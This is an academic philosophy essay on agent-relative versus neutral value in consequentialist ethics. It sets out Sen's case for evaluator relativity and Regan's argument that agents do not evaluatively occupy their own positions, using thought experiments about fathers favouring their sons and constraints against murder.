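# Agent-relative and neutral value: whether an agent's own point of view can have special standing in its evaluations

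## Neutral value and value relative to a position

In ethics, neutral value gives every evaluator the same ranking of outcomes. Agent-relative value can give different agents different rankings without any of them being mistaken. If pain has neutral disvalue, an outcome with less pain ranks above an otherwise similar outcome with more, whoever does the ranking. If the welfare of children has agent-relative value, a father may rightly rank an injury to his own child as worse than the same injury to a stranger's child, and the stranger may rightly rank them the other way round.

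According to Hammerton (2020), in *Relativized Rankings*, the classical utilitarians assumed that all value is neutral, and no consequentialist proposed agent-relative value until 1982, when the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen published *Rights and Agency*. Sen argued for what he called evaluator relativity, the view that how good an outcome is depends on the evaluator's position in relation to it. A year later Regan (1983), in *Against Evaluator Relativity*, replied that a theory of this kind gives up the main attraction of judging acts by their outcomes. The dispute is about whether an agent's own point of view can have special standing in its evaluations or is just one of the many from which somebody could evaluate.

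### Outcomes and rankings

An outcome, or state of affairs, is a way things could turn out, including the acts done in it. When Macbeth kills Duncan, the outcome contains both Duncan's death and the fact that Macbeth killed him. In *Objectivity and Position*, a lecture that restates his view, Sen (1992) sees no particular reason to leave acts out, though some readers will find it odd to count an act among its own consequences. He notes that even Bernard Williams, a leading critic of consequentialism, was willing to speak of a state of affairs that consists in someone's doing something. This matters because if outcomes left out who did what, no ranking of them could treat a murder by me differently from a murder by you.

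Consequentialism holds that acts are right or wrong because of how their outcomes rank from better to worse. In its classical form, the right act is the available act with the best outcome. Regan gives a more formal statement, which starts from a function that gives each state of affairs a score. A morality is consequence-based if it assigns such a function to every agent and directs each agent to make the score as high as possible. It is evaluator neutral if all agents have the same function, *V*, and evaluator relative if agents *a* and *b* have different functions, *V*ₐ and *V*ᵦ.

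To illustrate these definitions, suppose that Jones has a son, Tommy, and Smith has a son, John. Jones can help only one of the boys, both would benefit equally, and Smith then faces the same choice. On a neutral ranking based only on the boys' welfare, it makes no difference which boy is helped or who is choosing. An evaluator-relative morality could instead give Jones a function in which Tommy's welfare counts for more, and Smith one in which John's does. Jones then ought to help Tommy, and Smith ought to help John.

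Regan, otherwise a critic of the theory, argues that this does not breach universalizability, though it can appear to. Universalizability requires that a moral judgement about one person hold for anyone else in relevantly similar circumstances. If the options are described as "help Tommy" and "help John", the fathers must do different things, but if they are described as "help your own child" and "help the other", both must do the same thing. Regan warns, however, that the formal definition does not guarantee that a natural redescription will exist. A theory could assign Jones a function that gives high value to wilderness and Smith one that gives high value to energy-intensive industry, for no reason to do with either man. Such a theory would be arbitrary and would fail the universalizability test. A relative ranking therefore needs some relation between evaluator and outcome, such as being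 the victim's father, to explain why this evaluator has this ranking. Relations of that sort make up what Sen calls a position.

A neutral ranking can count it as good, from everyone's point of view, that parents look after their own children, so it is easily mistaken for a relative one. Hammerton distinguishes the two with a case in which a snake has bitten three children, and Kimbo, the father of one of them, has a single dose of antivenom. His daughter needs all of it. The other two need half each, and their parents are ready to give it to them. If the aim is for as many parents as possible to save their children, Kimbo should hand over the dose, because two parents will then succeed and only one will fail. But many people judge that he ought to save his daughter. A ranking of outcomes gives that verdict only if it counts Kimbo's neglecting his child as worse relative to Kimbo than several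 other parents' neglecting theirs.

### Good for, good according to, good relative to

"Good for me", "good according to me" and "good relative to me" mean different things. Something is good for me if it benefits me. It is good according to me if I believe it is good, though I may be wrong. It is good relative to me if it is high in the ranking that is correct for someone in my position, whether or not it benefits me or I realize it.

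When people call something good from someone's point of view, they usually mean that it benefits that person. In one of Regan's examples, Jones's hated uncle is about to discover a cure for Alzheimer's disease, but dies first and leaves Jones a fortune. People might well call the death good from Jones's point of view, meaning only that it served his interests. Agent-relative value has to be something else, since the special duties it is supposed to explain often call for sacrifice. Schroeder (2007) points out in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and ‘Good’* that a parent who gives up something precious for a child may do what is worse for the parent. A theory that made room for parental duty would still have to rank that outcome higher relative to the parent. An outcome can also be better for an agent but worse relative to her. In Hammerton's example, a murderer will kill Azra and another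 innocent person unless Azra kills an innocent third party. Killing is better for Azra, because she would survive, but a relative theory may still rank it as worse relative to her.

Calling something good relative to an agent does not imply that its value depends on the agent's mental states. Philosophers who accept agent-relative value disagree about whether it does, and Hammerton observes that neutral value leaves the same two options open. Suppose Jones is a cold father who cares nothing for Tommy. On a theory that bases the ranking on fatherhood alone, Tommy's broken leg would still be worse relative to Jones, and Jones would be mistaken not to care. Philosophers also dispute whether "good relative to" expresses any notion that people grasp before they meet the theory, and Schroeder is the leading doubter.

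Relative values also differ from relative reasons. A relative reason cannot be stated in full without referring to the person whose reason it is, while a relative value is a ranking of outcomes that is correct for one agent and not for another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates relative reasons with a telephone call. If I have reason to call a friend because the call would make someone happy, my reason is neutral, since I would have just as much reason to call a stranger whom it would please as much. If I have reason to call her because she is my friend, my reason is relative. One can accept relative reasons and still hold that all value is neutral. Thomas (1997) does so in *Values, Reasons and Perspectives*, holding that the values in a situation are the same for everyone but that what an agent has reason to do varies with the agent's position.

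### Why anyone wanted relative rankings

The motive came from a long-standing difficulty for consequentialism. Common-sense morality contains constraints, which are rules against doing a certain kind of act even to prevent others from doing more acts of that kind. Critics of consequentialism used to object by asking whether one should commit a murder if that were the only way to prevent two deaths. The example is not quite good enough, because a consequentialist can reply that one murder is worse than two deaths from illness or accident, so the outcome with the murder is worse.

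The reply fails once there are murders on both sides. In Schroeder's version, Franz can prevent Hans and Jens from committing one murder each, but only by committing a murder himself. Most people's intuition is that he must not. Suppose, purely for illustration, that every murder scores −1. If Franz murders, the total is −1; if he refrains, Hans and Jens go ahead and the total is −2. By this scoring, the outcome in which Franz kills is better, so he ought to kill. Treating murder as worse does not help, because it makes both outcomes worse. At −10 per murder, the totals are −10 and −20.

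If Franz's murders count as worse than other people's for every evaluator, Franz gets the right instruction but other people can get the wrong one. Suppose a murder by Franz scores −3 and a murder by anyone else scores −1. If Franz could prevent two murders by others by committing one himself, killing would score −3 and refraining −2, so he should refrain. But now suppose Hans could stop Franz from murdering someone by committing a murder of his own. Killing would score −1 and refraining −3, so Hans ought to kill, just to prevent a single murder by somebody else. Yet there is nothing special about Franz, and common sense puts Hans under the same constraint.

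One would like to say that a murder by any one of the three men, Franz, Hans or Jens, is worse than murders by the other two together. If badness simply adds up, these claims cannot all be true on a single ranking. If *f*, *h* and *j* stand for how bad a murder by each man is, then *f* must be greater than *h* + *j*, and *h* must be greater than *f* + *j*. Adding these inequalities gives *f* + *h* greater than *f* + *h* + 2*j*, which is possible only if *j* is less than zero, so that a murder by Jens would be good.

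If rankings are relative, the claims don't contradict each other, because each is true relative to a different man. For example, each person might score a murder they commit at −3 and a murder anyone else commits at −1. The table gives the scores when Franz has the choice.

| Outcome | Neutral score | Relative to Franz | Relative to Hans | Relative to Jens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franz murders; Hans and Jens do not | −1 | −3 | −1 | −1 |
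| Franz refrains; Hans and Jens murder once each | −2 | −2 | −4 | −4 |

Franz does best, relative to himself, by refraining from murder (−2 against −3). The same calculation applies to Hans if he is in Franz's position and can prevent one murder each by Franz and Jens, and likewise to Jens. Since each ought to bring about the outcome that is best relative to him, each is under a constraint against murder. Schroeder (2006), in *Not So Promising After All*, presents the same idea in the first person. If "worse" is relative to the speaker, each of the three can truly say that it is worse for him to commit a murder than for both of the others to do so.

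In Hans's column, the outcome in which Franz commits a murder is much better than the one in which he refrains, −1 against −4, because it spares Hans from becoming a murderer. Yet Hans must agree that Franz acts rightly in refraining, because whether an act is right depends on the ranking of the agent who performs it. Hammerton treats this as part of the standard understanding of agent-relative value. People therefore agree about who acted rightly even when they disagree, in a sense, about how well things went. Regan's main objection arises from this arrangement.

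How much worse a murder the agent commits has to be depends on how strict the constraint is. If a murder Franz commits has a value of −3 relative to him, he must not kill to prevent two murders but ought to kill to prevent four. Many people think a large enough number would override the constraint, though few would put it as low as four. A larger penalty raises that number, and someone who thinks the constraint is absolute can hold that a murder the agent commits is worse relative to that agent than any number of murders by others.

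The first of two complications is that Oddie and Milne proved in 1991, on fairly minimal assumptions, that some neutral ranking will always yield the verdicts one wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* reports the proof and adds that it does nothing to make the resulting ranking plausible as an account of which outcomes are better. As the calculation above shows, such a ranking could not just add up murders at a fixed rate for each murderer. So the case for relative rankings is that no *natural* neutral ranking fits common-sense morality, which is a weaker claim than people sometimes make.

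The other complication concerns time. Hammerton imagines a Raskolnikov who knows that he will shortly go on a killing spree, and that he can prevent it only by killing one person now. If each of his own murders scores −3, killing now ranks higher because he commits fewer murders. Some philosophers accept that result. Others think that he must not kill today even to stop himself from killing more people next week. To accommodate their view, the ranking has to be relative to times as well as to agents, so a position may include a date.

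### Sen's case for evaluator relativity

The usefulness of relative rankings to consequentialists is no reason to believe that outcomes really have relative value, since one can always write down a different list of scores for each person. In *Rights and Agency*, Sen tried to show that there is nothing strange about goodness varying with the position from which someone judges it, by comparing it to beauty. Mount Everest may be beautiful from five miles to the south but not from five miles to the east. Someone can assert both without contradiction, and neither statement merely reports private taste, because anyone who doubts it can go and stand in the same spot. On Regan's account, Sen suggests that moral evaluation could likewise be objective and still depend on where one stands, though Regan rejects the analogy.

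An evaluator's moral position consists of their relations to what happened and has little to do with physical location. In his 1983 reply to Regan, Sen wrote that an evaluator "may be morally involved in the state of affairs he is evaluating" (quoted in Thomas). The evaluator may have done the deed, for example, or be the victim's father. If evaluation ought to take account of involvement, we should not expect an involved person and an uninvolved one to reach the same result.

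Sen took his examples from Shakespeare. He asked why the moral value of the state of affairs in which Othello has strangled his wife Desdemona must be the same from the position of Othello, her "husband, lover and killer", as from that of someone uninvolved. Schroeder cites the passage as a typical attempt to make relative value sound familiar. The 1992 lecture adds the example of Macbeth and Lady Macbeth, who have good reason to view the state in which Duncan is dead differently from how others can. It also holds that Othello is not free to see Desdemona's death as a bystander may.

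In the lecture, Sen argues that critics of consequentialism judge acts and outcomes inconsistently. The critics compare killing someone with failing to prevent a killing by a third person. In both cases somebody dies and somebody commits murder, so they argue that the outcomes differ only in who is involved. Since the acts differ greatly in how wrong they are, the critics conclude that the wrongness cannot come from the outcomes and that consequentialism must be false. Sen replies that they allow it to matter that an act is the agent's own when they judge acts, but require the agent to view outcomes from no particular position, without explaining why. If the acts are part of the outcome, the agent's special relation to the act is also a relation to the outcome.

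Sen then reverses the comparison, considering one outcome and two people. Person A has committed a murder. Person B has not, but shares all of A's ethical principles. Sen thinks it begs the question to insist from the start that both must regard the outcome as bad in exactly the same way, since how each should regard it is what is at issue. He calls it arbitrary to rule out that someone might take a special interest in his own acts when evaluating states that contain them. This goes further than his *Rights and Agency* had ten years earlier, which, as Regan remarks, explored evaluator-relative theories with interest and apparent favour but did not recommend one.

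Sen's argument works against the critics he has in mind, because they cannot refute every form of consequentialism by assuming that outcomes have only neutral value. It does less to show that outcomes have any other kind of value. Someone can agree that Othello ought to feel a horror and remorse that would be out of place in a bystander, and that he has to answer for the death in a way that nobody else does. They can still think that Desdemona's murder is exactly as bad relative to him as it is relative to Iago or the audience.

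### Varying by position and varying by person

Sen answers the worry that evaluator relativity makes goodness a matter of opinion by letting evaluations vary with the evaluator's position but not with the person who occupies it. *Individual judgments and social choice in Sen’s idea of justice and democracy* (Gilardone and Baujard, 2013) quotes his 1982 statement that evaluators may rank outcomes differently only so far as they "differ from each other in their respective positions". Two people in the same position must therefore reach the same ranking. If Jones may rate Tommy's broken leg as especially bad, it is because he is Tommy's father, and anyone else who was Tommy's father would have to rate it that way too.

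Sen's lecture develops this into a general account of objectivity. The moon looks small from the earth. That statement depends on a position, and it conflicts neither with what astronomers know about the moon's mass nor with how big it looked to Neil Armstrong. It is not subjective, because another person standing in the same place can confirm it. Sen calls an observation or judgement positionally objective if it stays the same when a different person takes the same position. A subjective judgement has its source in the person's mind or is peculiar to that person. One of his examples is a sincere racist who is convinced, without having looked at any evidence, that the members of some race have terrible defects of character. His belief comes from his imagination, on a matter where he ought to have observed.

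Trans-positional objectivity is more demanding, since it requires combining what people observe from various positions, with some judgment, into a view that is not tied to any one position. The moon's actual size, for example, is a trans-positional matter. Sen thinks that what philosophers call the view from nowhere, after a book by Thomas Nagel, is really a combined view of this kind, and he warns that a suitable one may not always exist.

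Whether an observation is positionally objective depends on what the description of the position includes. Suppose a terrified man sees a rolled umbrella in a stranger's hand and takes it for a gun. If his position is simply that of someone who meets a stranger with an umbrella in good light, his observation is not positionally objective, because most people in that position would see an umbrella. If the description also includes his terror, the observation becomes positionally objective, since anyone that frightened might see a gun. Sen admits that one could add mental tendencies and personal quirks until every observation counted as positionally objective from its own exhaustively described position. The distinction between position and person would then be empty. He relies on the fact that descriptions of positions normally stop well short of that. In ethics, a position can therefore include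 being a father or having done the deed, but it should not include Jones's temper or his views on wilderness, because that would readmit the arbitrary theories that universalizability excludes.

A positionally objective belief can also be mistaken. At the time of the lecture, the Indian state of Kerala had a life expectancy of more than 70 years, against a national average of 57, yet its people reported by far the highest rate of illness in the country. People in Bihar and Uttar Pradesh reported very little illness and died much younger. Sen attributes the difference in reported illness to schooling and medical care, which make people better at noticing that they are ill. The reports from Bihar followed a pattern, and others in the same circumstances would have given them, but they were a poor guide to who was healthy. Elsewhere, as Gilardone and Baujard recount, Sen adopted Marx's term "objective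 illusion" for a belief that is positionally objective but mistaken.

Evaluator relativity therefore needs more than the result that any father would share a father's ranking, since the shared ranking could still be an illusion of fatherhood. Another of Sen's examples comes nearer to what the theory requires, because it concerns what to do. You toss a fair coin, see how it landed, and cover it with your palm before I can look. Even odds are the right odds for me, or anyone in my position, to bet at, although the coin has already landed. Here the positional judgement is the one that ought to guide my action. But the parallel with the father is incomplete, because I would drop my even odds at once if you told me what you had seen, whereas Jones has no reason to drop his concern for Tommy on learning how a bystander ranks the boy's injury.

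Jones's ranking would be more than an appearance if goodness had no counterpart to the moon's real size, so that the broken leg had no position-free amount of badness for the father's view to distort. Sen held this view. In his 1983 reply, the goodness of a state depends on the evaluator's position intrinsically, and not merely as a means to something else. He allowed that a state might be good from every position, but took this to show only "interpositional invariance", as Thomas quotes him, meaning that the positional verdicts happen to agree while goodness remains positional. His examples of things that may well be bad from every position, whoever suffers them, were starvation and acute suffering. An evaluator-relative theory can thus leave a great deal of moral agreement in place. Hammerton calls a theory relative in a weak sense if it merely indexes its rankings to agents, and relative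 in a strong sense, the only one that helps with Franz, if different rankings then turn out to be correct for different agents.

Sen also held that a person should evaluate from their own position. An evaluator can imagine how the outcome would rank from somebody else's place, and may do so accurately. But Sen wrote in 1983 that the evaluator is not free to choose the position from which to evaluate. He had given the reason in 1982, writing that one of the positions in the state is "peculiarly your own". Gilardone and Baujard quote both passages.

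## Regan's argument that agents do not evaluatively occupy their own positions

Sen held that one position in a state of affairs is distinctively the evaluator's own. Regan accepts that Jones, not Smith, is Tommy's father, but denies that this gives the father's position special standing in Jones's evaluations. If goodness is always goodness from some position, Jones can evaluate an outcome as correctly from Smith's position as from his own, and his evaluations do not settle which of the two positions he should act on.

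### Consistent and universal theories

Regan grants at the outset that a relative theory need not contradict itself. If Jones ought to raise one score and Smith another, they may get in each other's way, but their instructions are consistent, just as the rules of chess are consistent although each player must try to beat the other. Regan grants this even for ethical egoism, the view that each person ought to do what is best for himself, though he thinks his argument partly vindicates G. E. Moore's attack on that view.

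He also grants that a relative theory can be universalizable, so long as some natural redescription has Jones and Smith doing the same thing. A formula from Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) helps show how a principle can be both relative and universal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nagel held that every reason is backed by a general principle of roughly this form: for every person *p* and every event *A*, if *A* has a certain feature, then *p* has reason to promote *A*. In a relative principle, the feature itself mentions *p*. For example, if *A* will help *p*'s child, then *p* has reason to promote *A*. This principle applies to everyone without naming anyone, since *p* stands for each person in turn, yet it gives Jones a reason to help Tommy and Smith a reason to help John.

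According to Regan, the relativity appears only because Sen defines it for acts under neutral descriptions, such as "help Tommy". Someone who believes that all value is neutral may insist that these are the proper descriptions, but they cannot use universalizability to rule out "help your own child", because it is a somewhat impressionistic notion and the description is natural enough.

Universalizability is also a weak requirement. A principle that gives every person reason to promote whatever helps the child next door meets it too, since the principle names no particular person and applies to everyone. If Jones and Smith are neighbours, Jones should help Smith's child John, and Smith should help Jones's child Tommy. Hardly anyone would accept this principle, but its form is acceptable. A defender of relative value therefore has to explain why each agent should act on the ranking from their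 own position rather than a neighbour's, and universalizability does not explain this.

Regan says he has trouble understanding the notion of "good from a point of view", but he also says he has no positive argument that it is incoherent. Hammerton cites him as a leading source of an "incoherence argument" against relative value. That label fits Regan's doubts about the notion better than it fits his main argument, in which he allows that the notion may be coherent and asks what it could explain.

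### The look of a mountain and a broken leg

Regan begins by raising doubts about Sen's comparison with Mount Everest. The goodness in question is moral goodness, which Regan takes to mean something like deserving approval when considered dispassionately and in a moral frame of mind. He asks whether this kind of goodness could vary with the evaluator's position, as a mountain's beauty does.

Regan accepts what Sen says about the mountain. Someone who says that Everest is beautiful from five miles to the south is saying something about how it looks from there. Everest really does look that way from that spot, so the look is not an illusion. It looks different from the east because light of a different pattern, in colour and intensity, reaches the eye there. The look and the light are not the same thing, but the difference in the light fully explains the difference in the look. Since the two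 viewers see different looks, it is not surprising that both can be right when one calls what he sees beautiful and the other does not.

Suppose that Tommy has broken his leg. Jones says it is a terrible thing. Smith says it is a shame when anyone breaks a bone, but this is not as bad as Jones makes out. Can both be correct? Regan finds nothing in this case that corresponds to the light, since the two men do not receive different patterns of "moral light". Nothing corresponds to the look either. A viewer can take in how Everest looks from the south and then consider whether that look is beautiful. The broken leg "looks" terrible from Jones's moral position, but that look already is his moral judgement, so it cannot explain the judgement.

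Sen might reply that before either man makes a moral judgement, Jones sees his own son's broken leg and Smith sees the broken leg of somebody else's son. But these are two descriptions of one leg, whereas how Everest looks from the south and how it looks from the east are two different things. The men would be evaluating different things if Jones were judging how the accident affects his own relationship with Tommy and the world, and Smith how it affects his. But then what each of us ought to value would always be some aspect of our own relationships. Even if Jones seemed an ideal father, he would love the boy essentially as "my son" and not as Tommy. Regan finds this unacceptable and assumes that Sen would too.

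More probably, Sen would say that the men are talking about the same leg but stand in different moral relations to it, as two viewers stand in different physical relations to one mountain. Regan answers that he knows exactly how a physical relation to Everest leads to a particular judgement of its beauty, but that he can think of nothing similar in the moral case, even when reminded that Jones is the father. The closest idea he can find is that Jones ought to care more about the broken leg than Smith does. He sets this aside as a rather different idea, though Hammerton reports that several later philosophers have explained relative value in such terms.

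This objection removes one argument for evaluator relativity but does not refute the view. Fatherhood is as public a fact as a viewer's location, and it exists before anyone judges the injury to the leg, so Sen could say that it plays the same role as the light. But he has no account of how being the father makes the injury worse relative to Jones, and the example of the mountain does not provide one.

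### What goodness has to explain

The main argument starts from the demand that consequentialism explain why acts are right. Traditional consequentialists hold that right acts are right *because* their outcomes are good, not just that the two go together. Suppose a doctor ought to treat the patient in greater pain first. The consequentialist explanation is that less suffering is better than more, and we can consider whether that is true without asking what any doctor should do. Schroeder lists this kind of explanation, which he calls "Explained by Good", among the attractions of consequentialism, and doubts that an agent-relative theory can provide it.

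Regan asks whether "good from Jones's point of view" can mean anything that would deliver what was promised. A point of view here is what Sen calls a position. Regan considers three readings. He is confident that Sen intends the last, but he discusses the other two because he thinks it is not obvious to everyone that they are wrong, and because their failures show what the last must be like.

### If Jones may call the outcome simply good

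On one reading, when an outcome is good from Jones's point of view, only Jones may say simply that it is good. His position justifies him in saying so but is not part of what he means. Suppose Smith had to choose between the boys and helped his son, John. Jones must say that Smith acted rightly, since a father ought to favour his own child. But he must also say that Smith did not produce the best consequences, since from Jones's point of view it would have been better for Tommy to get the help.

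Jones has reached this paradoxical-sounding conclusion by following the theory. He judges what Smith should have done by putting himself hypothetically in Smith's position, but he judges the outcome itself from his own position.

Jones cannot remove the paradox by using his own point of view only for the consequences of his own acts, and Smith's for the consequences of Smith's, because one outcome can be a consequence of acts by both men. They may act independently and produce a joint effect, or one may influence the other. If Jones persuades Smith to help John, Jones has to rank the result below the alternative because it is a consequence of his own persuasion, and above it because it is a consequence of Smith's choice. These rankings contradict each other, since they are about the same outcome and neither includes a reference to a position in its meaning.

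Regan also thinks that Jones cannot simply accept the paradox, because he has no way to explain why Smith's act was right. It does not help to repeat that the act had the best consequences from Smith's point of view, because on this reading Jones has to regard Smith's evaluation as false. Jones believes that it would have been simply better for Tommy to get the help, and Smith believes the opposite. A false evaluation may explain why Smith *thinks* he acted rightly. It might even excuse him if he had acted wrongly, as a misleading label may excuse a nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug. But Jones cannot conclude that Smith's act really was right from an evaluation that he himself rejects.

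Schroeder finds the same fault in appeals to points of view about murder. If Franz must not kill because a murder by him is worse "from his point of view", and it is not in fact worse, then the theory can explain constraints only if points of view are systematically mistaken about what is better than what. The usual understanding of relative value, as Hammerton describes it, avoids this result because no agent treats her own ranking as a standard for everyone. Defenders of relative value can therefore give up the point-of-view reading without loss, but they must also give up the plain, unrelativized "good" that came with it.

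### If "good" means what Jones must produce

Jones might try to avoid the conflict by saying that Smith's consequences were good in the sense of being the ones Smith was supposed to produce. This suggests another reading, on which Jones's point of view applies to outcomes *considered as* consequences of Jones's acts. We can then evaluate the outcome in which John gets the help both when we ask what Jones should have done and when we ask what Smith should have done. The two evaluations no longer conflict, because each is part of the answer to a different question.

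The drawback is that the notion of goodness can now be used only to choose and judge acts. Calling an outcome good from Jones's point of view means only that Jones must bring it about. This implies that he ought to do so but doesn't explain why. For example, if Franz's score of −3 for a murder he commits himself only records that he must not kill to prevent two murders, then the score is the constraint written as a number, so it cannot explain the constraint.

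Regan admits that the ranking still explains something in a thin sense. If somebody asks why Jones ought to help Tommy, one can answer that this outcome is highest in the ranking the theory gives Jones. But one cannot add that Jones has this ranking because it orders outcomes by their goodness, since "goodness" here is only a name for what the ranking puts high. The theory lacks a reason for anyone to pursue what the ranking puts high, as well as a reason to give the ranking to Jones rather than someone else. If a theory required Jones to have as many red doors in his street as possible, then on this reading red doors would be good from his point of view, but their goodness would give neither him nor anyone else a reason to paint one.

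### If goodness is always relative

Judgements of relative goodness need two properties to explain why acts are right. They must be free-standing, meaning they have significance outside choosing and judging acts. Jones must be able to judge that Tommy's broken leg is a terrible thing even if nobody caused the accident or could have prevented it. The judgements must also be thoroughly relative. Jones may say "that is good" for short, but the reference to a position must be part of what he means, not just part of his grounds for saying it.

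Claims about relative goodness have to work like claims about the time of day, in which the speaker's position is part of the meaning and not just part of the grounds. If I look out of my window and say that it is raining, the window is part of my grounds, but what I say is not about the window. If I say that it is five o'clock, I mean that it is five o'clock here, so someone on another continent who says that it is midnight does not contradict me.

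Judgements that something is beautiful from a particular place have both properties. One can admire Everest from the south without having anything to decide, and "from the south" is always part of what one means. Regan therefore calls the analogy excellent for showing what judgements of relative goodness would have to be like, although he thinks it does little to show that there can be any. He now concedes, for the sake of argument, that such judgements are possible.

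The scores below, which are purely illustrative, show what the concession gives to Jones and Smith.

| Outcome | Relative to Tommy's father | Relative to John's father | Relative to a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tommy gets the help | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| John gets the help | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The men can agree on every figure. Tommy's getting the help scores 3 relative to Tommy's father, and that is true whether Smith or Jones says it. Nobody's evaluation is false any longer, and the scores are more than a record of what each man must do. We still need a step from the table to a conclusion about how Jones should act.

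### Why act on this point of view?

Regan imagines questioning Jones, who has just done something with consequences that were good from his own point of view and bad from Smith's. Jones says he did it because it had good consequences. He readily agrees that he means good from his own point of view, and that he knew they were bad from Smith's. Regan then asks why he chose to evaluate the consequences from Jones's point of view and not Smith's. Jones answers, with some irritation, that the point of view Regan insists on calling "Jones's" is *his*.

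Regan does not accept this answer. He says Jones would concede the objection by appealing to the theory, under which each agent should maximize what is good from his own point of view. The scores in the table would then figure in the account of why Jones acted rightly, since they determine what counts as good from his point of view, but they would not explain why he should go by one column instead of another.

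Regan distinguishes two ways of occupying a position, in reply to the seemingly obvious claim that Jones should promote the good as it appears from the position he occupies. Jones *empirically* occupies a position if he in fact stands in the relations that make it up. Since he is Tommy's father, he empirically occupies the position of Tommy's father. He *evaluatively* occupies a position if his role as an evaluator requires him to give it special prominence.

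"My point of view" usually refers to a position that the speaker occupies in the evaluative sense. Suppose that all value is neutral, and that Jones and Smith disagree about whether a clinic or a school would do their town more good. We might say that the clinic is better from Jones's point of view, meaning that this is his best judgement about a question with one right answer. It would be silly to ask why he goes by his own point of view here and not Smith's. He believes that the clinic is better, so he also believes that Smith is mistaken. If Smith persuades him, the school becomes better from Jones's point of view as well. As Regan puts it, Jones has no alternative but to give his own best judgement special prominence.

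On a relative theory, when Jones says that Tommy's broken leg is a terrible thing, he means that it is terrible from the point of view of someone who happens to be Tommy's father. Regan holds that the judgement has no evaluative content beyond this. Jones can add, just as truly, that the injury is less bad from the point of view of a man who is not the boy's father. All his evaluations are relative to some point of view, and nothing in them connects him to one in particular. So he occupies the father's position empirically but not evaluatively.

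"Because it is mine" sounds like a complete answer because in the ordinary sense it would be one. Sen's example of the covered coin uses that ordinary sense, since even odds express my best judgement about a coin that has already landed one way.

The objection that Jones could not have been anyone else does not answer Regan's argument. Regan is willing to say that Jones necessarily occupies his position empirically, in whatever sense a person was necessarily born in his own birthplace. But this is still a fact about who Jones is, and it does not determine which column of the table he should act on.

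### The argument step by step

Regan does not number his steps, but one can set them out like this:

1. Traditional consequentialism accounts for the rightness of acts by the goodness of their outcomes.
2. In an evaluator-relative theory, every judgement of goodness is relative to some position, and the reference to that position is part of what the judgement means.
3. Jones can therefore make correct judgements relative to the position of Tommy's father, and equally correct ones relative to the position of John's father or a stranger.
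4. Nothing in the content of these judgements gives any one position special prominence for Jones.
5. So Jones does not evaluatively occupy the position of Tommy's father, although he occupies it empirically.
6. Rankings relative to different positions can favour different acts, so what Jones ought to do depends on which ranking he should act on.
7. His judgements of goodness do not settle this, and the fact that he is Tommy's father is not a judgement of goodness.
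8. The theory therefore needs a further principle, that each agent should act on the ranking of the position he empirically occupies, and the goodness of outcomes does not explain that principle.
9. So an evaluator-relative theory does not fully account for the rightness of acts by the goodness of their outcomes.

If goodness is relative in the way the second premise describes, it is hard to deny that Jones can make correct judgements relative to Smith's position, and Sen himself thought that evaluators could do this. The fifth step is easier to doubt. The definition of evaluative occupation concerns what an evaluator must give prominence to *in his role as an evaluator*, while the fourth premise concerns only the content of his judgements. Someone could agree that the content favours no position and still hold that the role does. Sen replied along these lines. In a passage Thomas quotes,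 he wrote that one of the roles is the evaluator's own and that this "closes" the system.

Regan's argument also assumes that when Jones calls the accident terrible, we can paraphrase his judgement in terms of "someone who happens to be Tommy's father" without losing any evaluative content. Smith could make the paraphrased judgement too. But if Jones's thought that *his* son has been hurt has evaluative content that the paraphrase omits, something in his evaluations may connect him to one position.

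### Acting and admiring

After distinguishing the two kinds of occupation, Regan returns to the Everest example and finds a second difference. If Jones and Smith were looking at the mountain from different places, and someone asked Jones whether it is better for Everest to be beautiful from where he is than from where Smith is, he would presumably say no. He might add that he likes it better when the mountain is beautiful from where he is standing, but that is a separate question from whether it is better.

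Jones might next be asked whether it is better for the world to be good from his point of view than from Smith's. A cautious Jones will again say no, or else that the question is meaningless because "better" is always relative to a point of view. He could also say yes, adding that he means better from his own point of view. But then the same problem arises again, because Smith can say with equal truth that it is better, from Smith's point of view, for the world to be good from Smith's.

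Yet when Jones acts, he tries to make the world as good as possible from his own point of view. He thus seems to imply that a world that is good from his point of view is better than one that is good from Smith's, a claim he was too cautious to make. Regan considers a milder interpretation, on which Jones implies only that he *ought* to maximize the good from his own point of view. But Jones must still explain why he ought to, given that other points of view have "precisely equal credentials".

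Two people who see Everest from different sides can agree with everything the other says about its beauty, and neither has to act on it. Jones and Smith can likewise agree about every relative evaluation of what happens to their sons, but if there is help for only one boy, whoever gives it must favour one ranking over another. Aesthetic judgement forces no such choice, so the compatibility of judgements about Everest is no evidence that judgements of relative goodness could guide action on their own.

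### The gap in the explanation

Regan argues that we say much less than we seem to when we say that Jones should act on the ranking of the position he occupies empirically *because he occupies it*. This kind of occupation is different from the kind that comes with having a best judgement. Perhaps Jones should still act on that ranking, and Regan does not say that he should act on Smith's instead or be indifferent between the two.

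He also admits that this argument is weaker than his arguments against the other readings. If Jones may call outcomes simply good, his judgements of goodness openly conflict with his judgements of which acts are right. If "good" means only what Jones must produce, his judgements of goodness are too insubstantial to explain anything. If goodness is free-standing and always relative, his judgements of goodness explain a great deal but leave one question unanswered. Regan considers whether he is begging the question by demanding an explanation so complete that only a neutral theory could supply it. He thinks he is not, but allows that it isn't always easy to tell.

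How much the unanswered question matters depends on what one thinks a neutral theory explains. A neutral consequentialist also needs a principle to get from goodness to action, namely that agents ought to bring about the best outcome. The relative consequentialist's principle is that agents ought to bring about the outcome that is best relative to them. Neither theory derives its principle from the way it ranks outcomes. But the relative principle also picks out one ranking for each agent from among many that are equally correct, whereas a neutral theory has only one ranking. Someone who finds it self-evident that agents should aim at the best outcome will think that relative theories have lost something important. Someone who thinks that even the neutral principle needs a defence may find the relative one only slightly worse off.

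Regan allows that perhaps we should not insist on the "extra degree of completeness" that neutral theories have, but he maintains that the difference is real and concerns something central to what consequentialists have historically wanted. His argument therefore counts most against those who turned to relative value to keep the consequentialist explanation of right and wrong while accepting constraints and special duties. A philosopher who wants only a convenient way to represent common-sense morality as a set of rankings can accept the whole argument, since it changes none of the verdicts about Franz or the two fathers.

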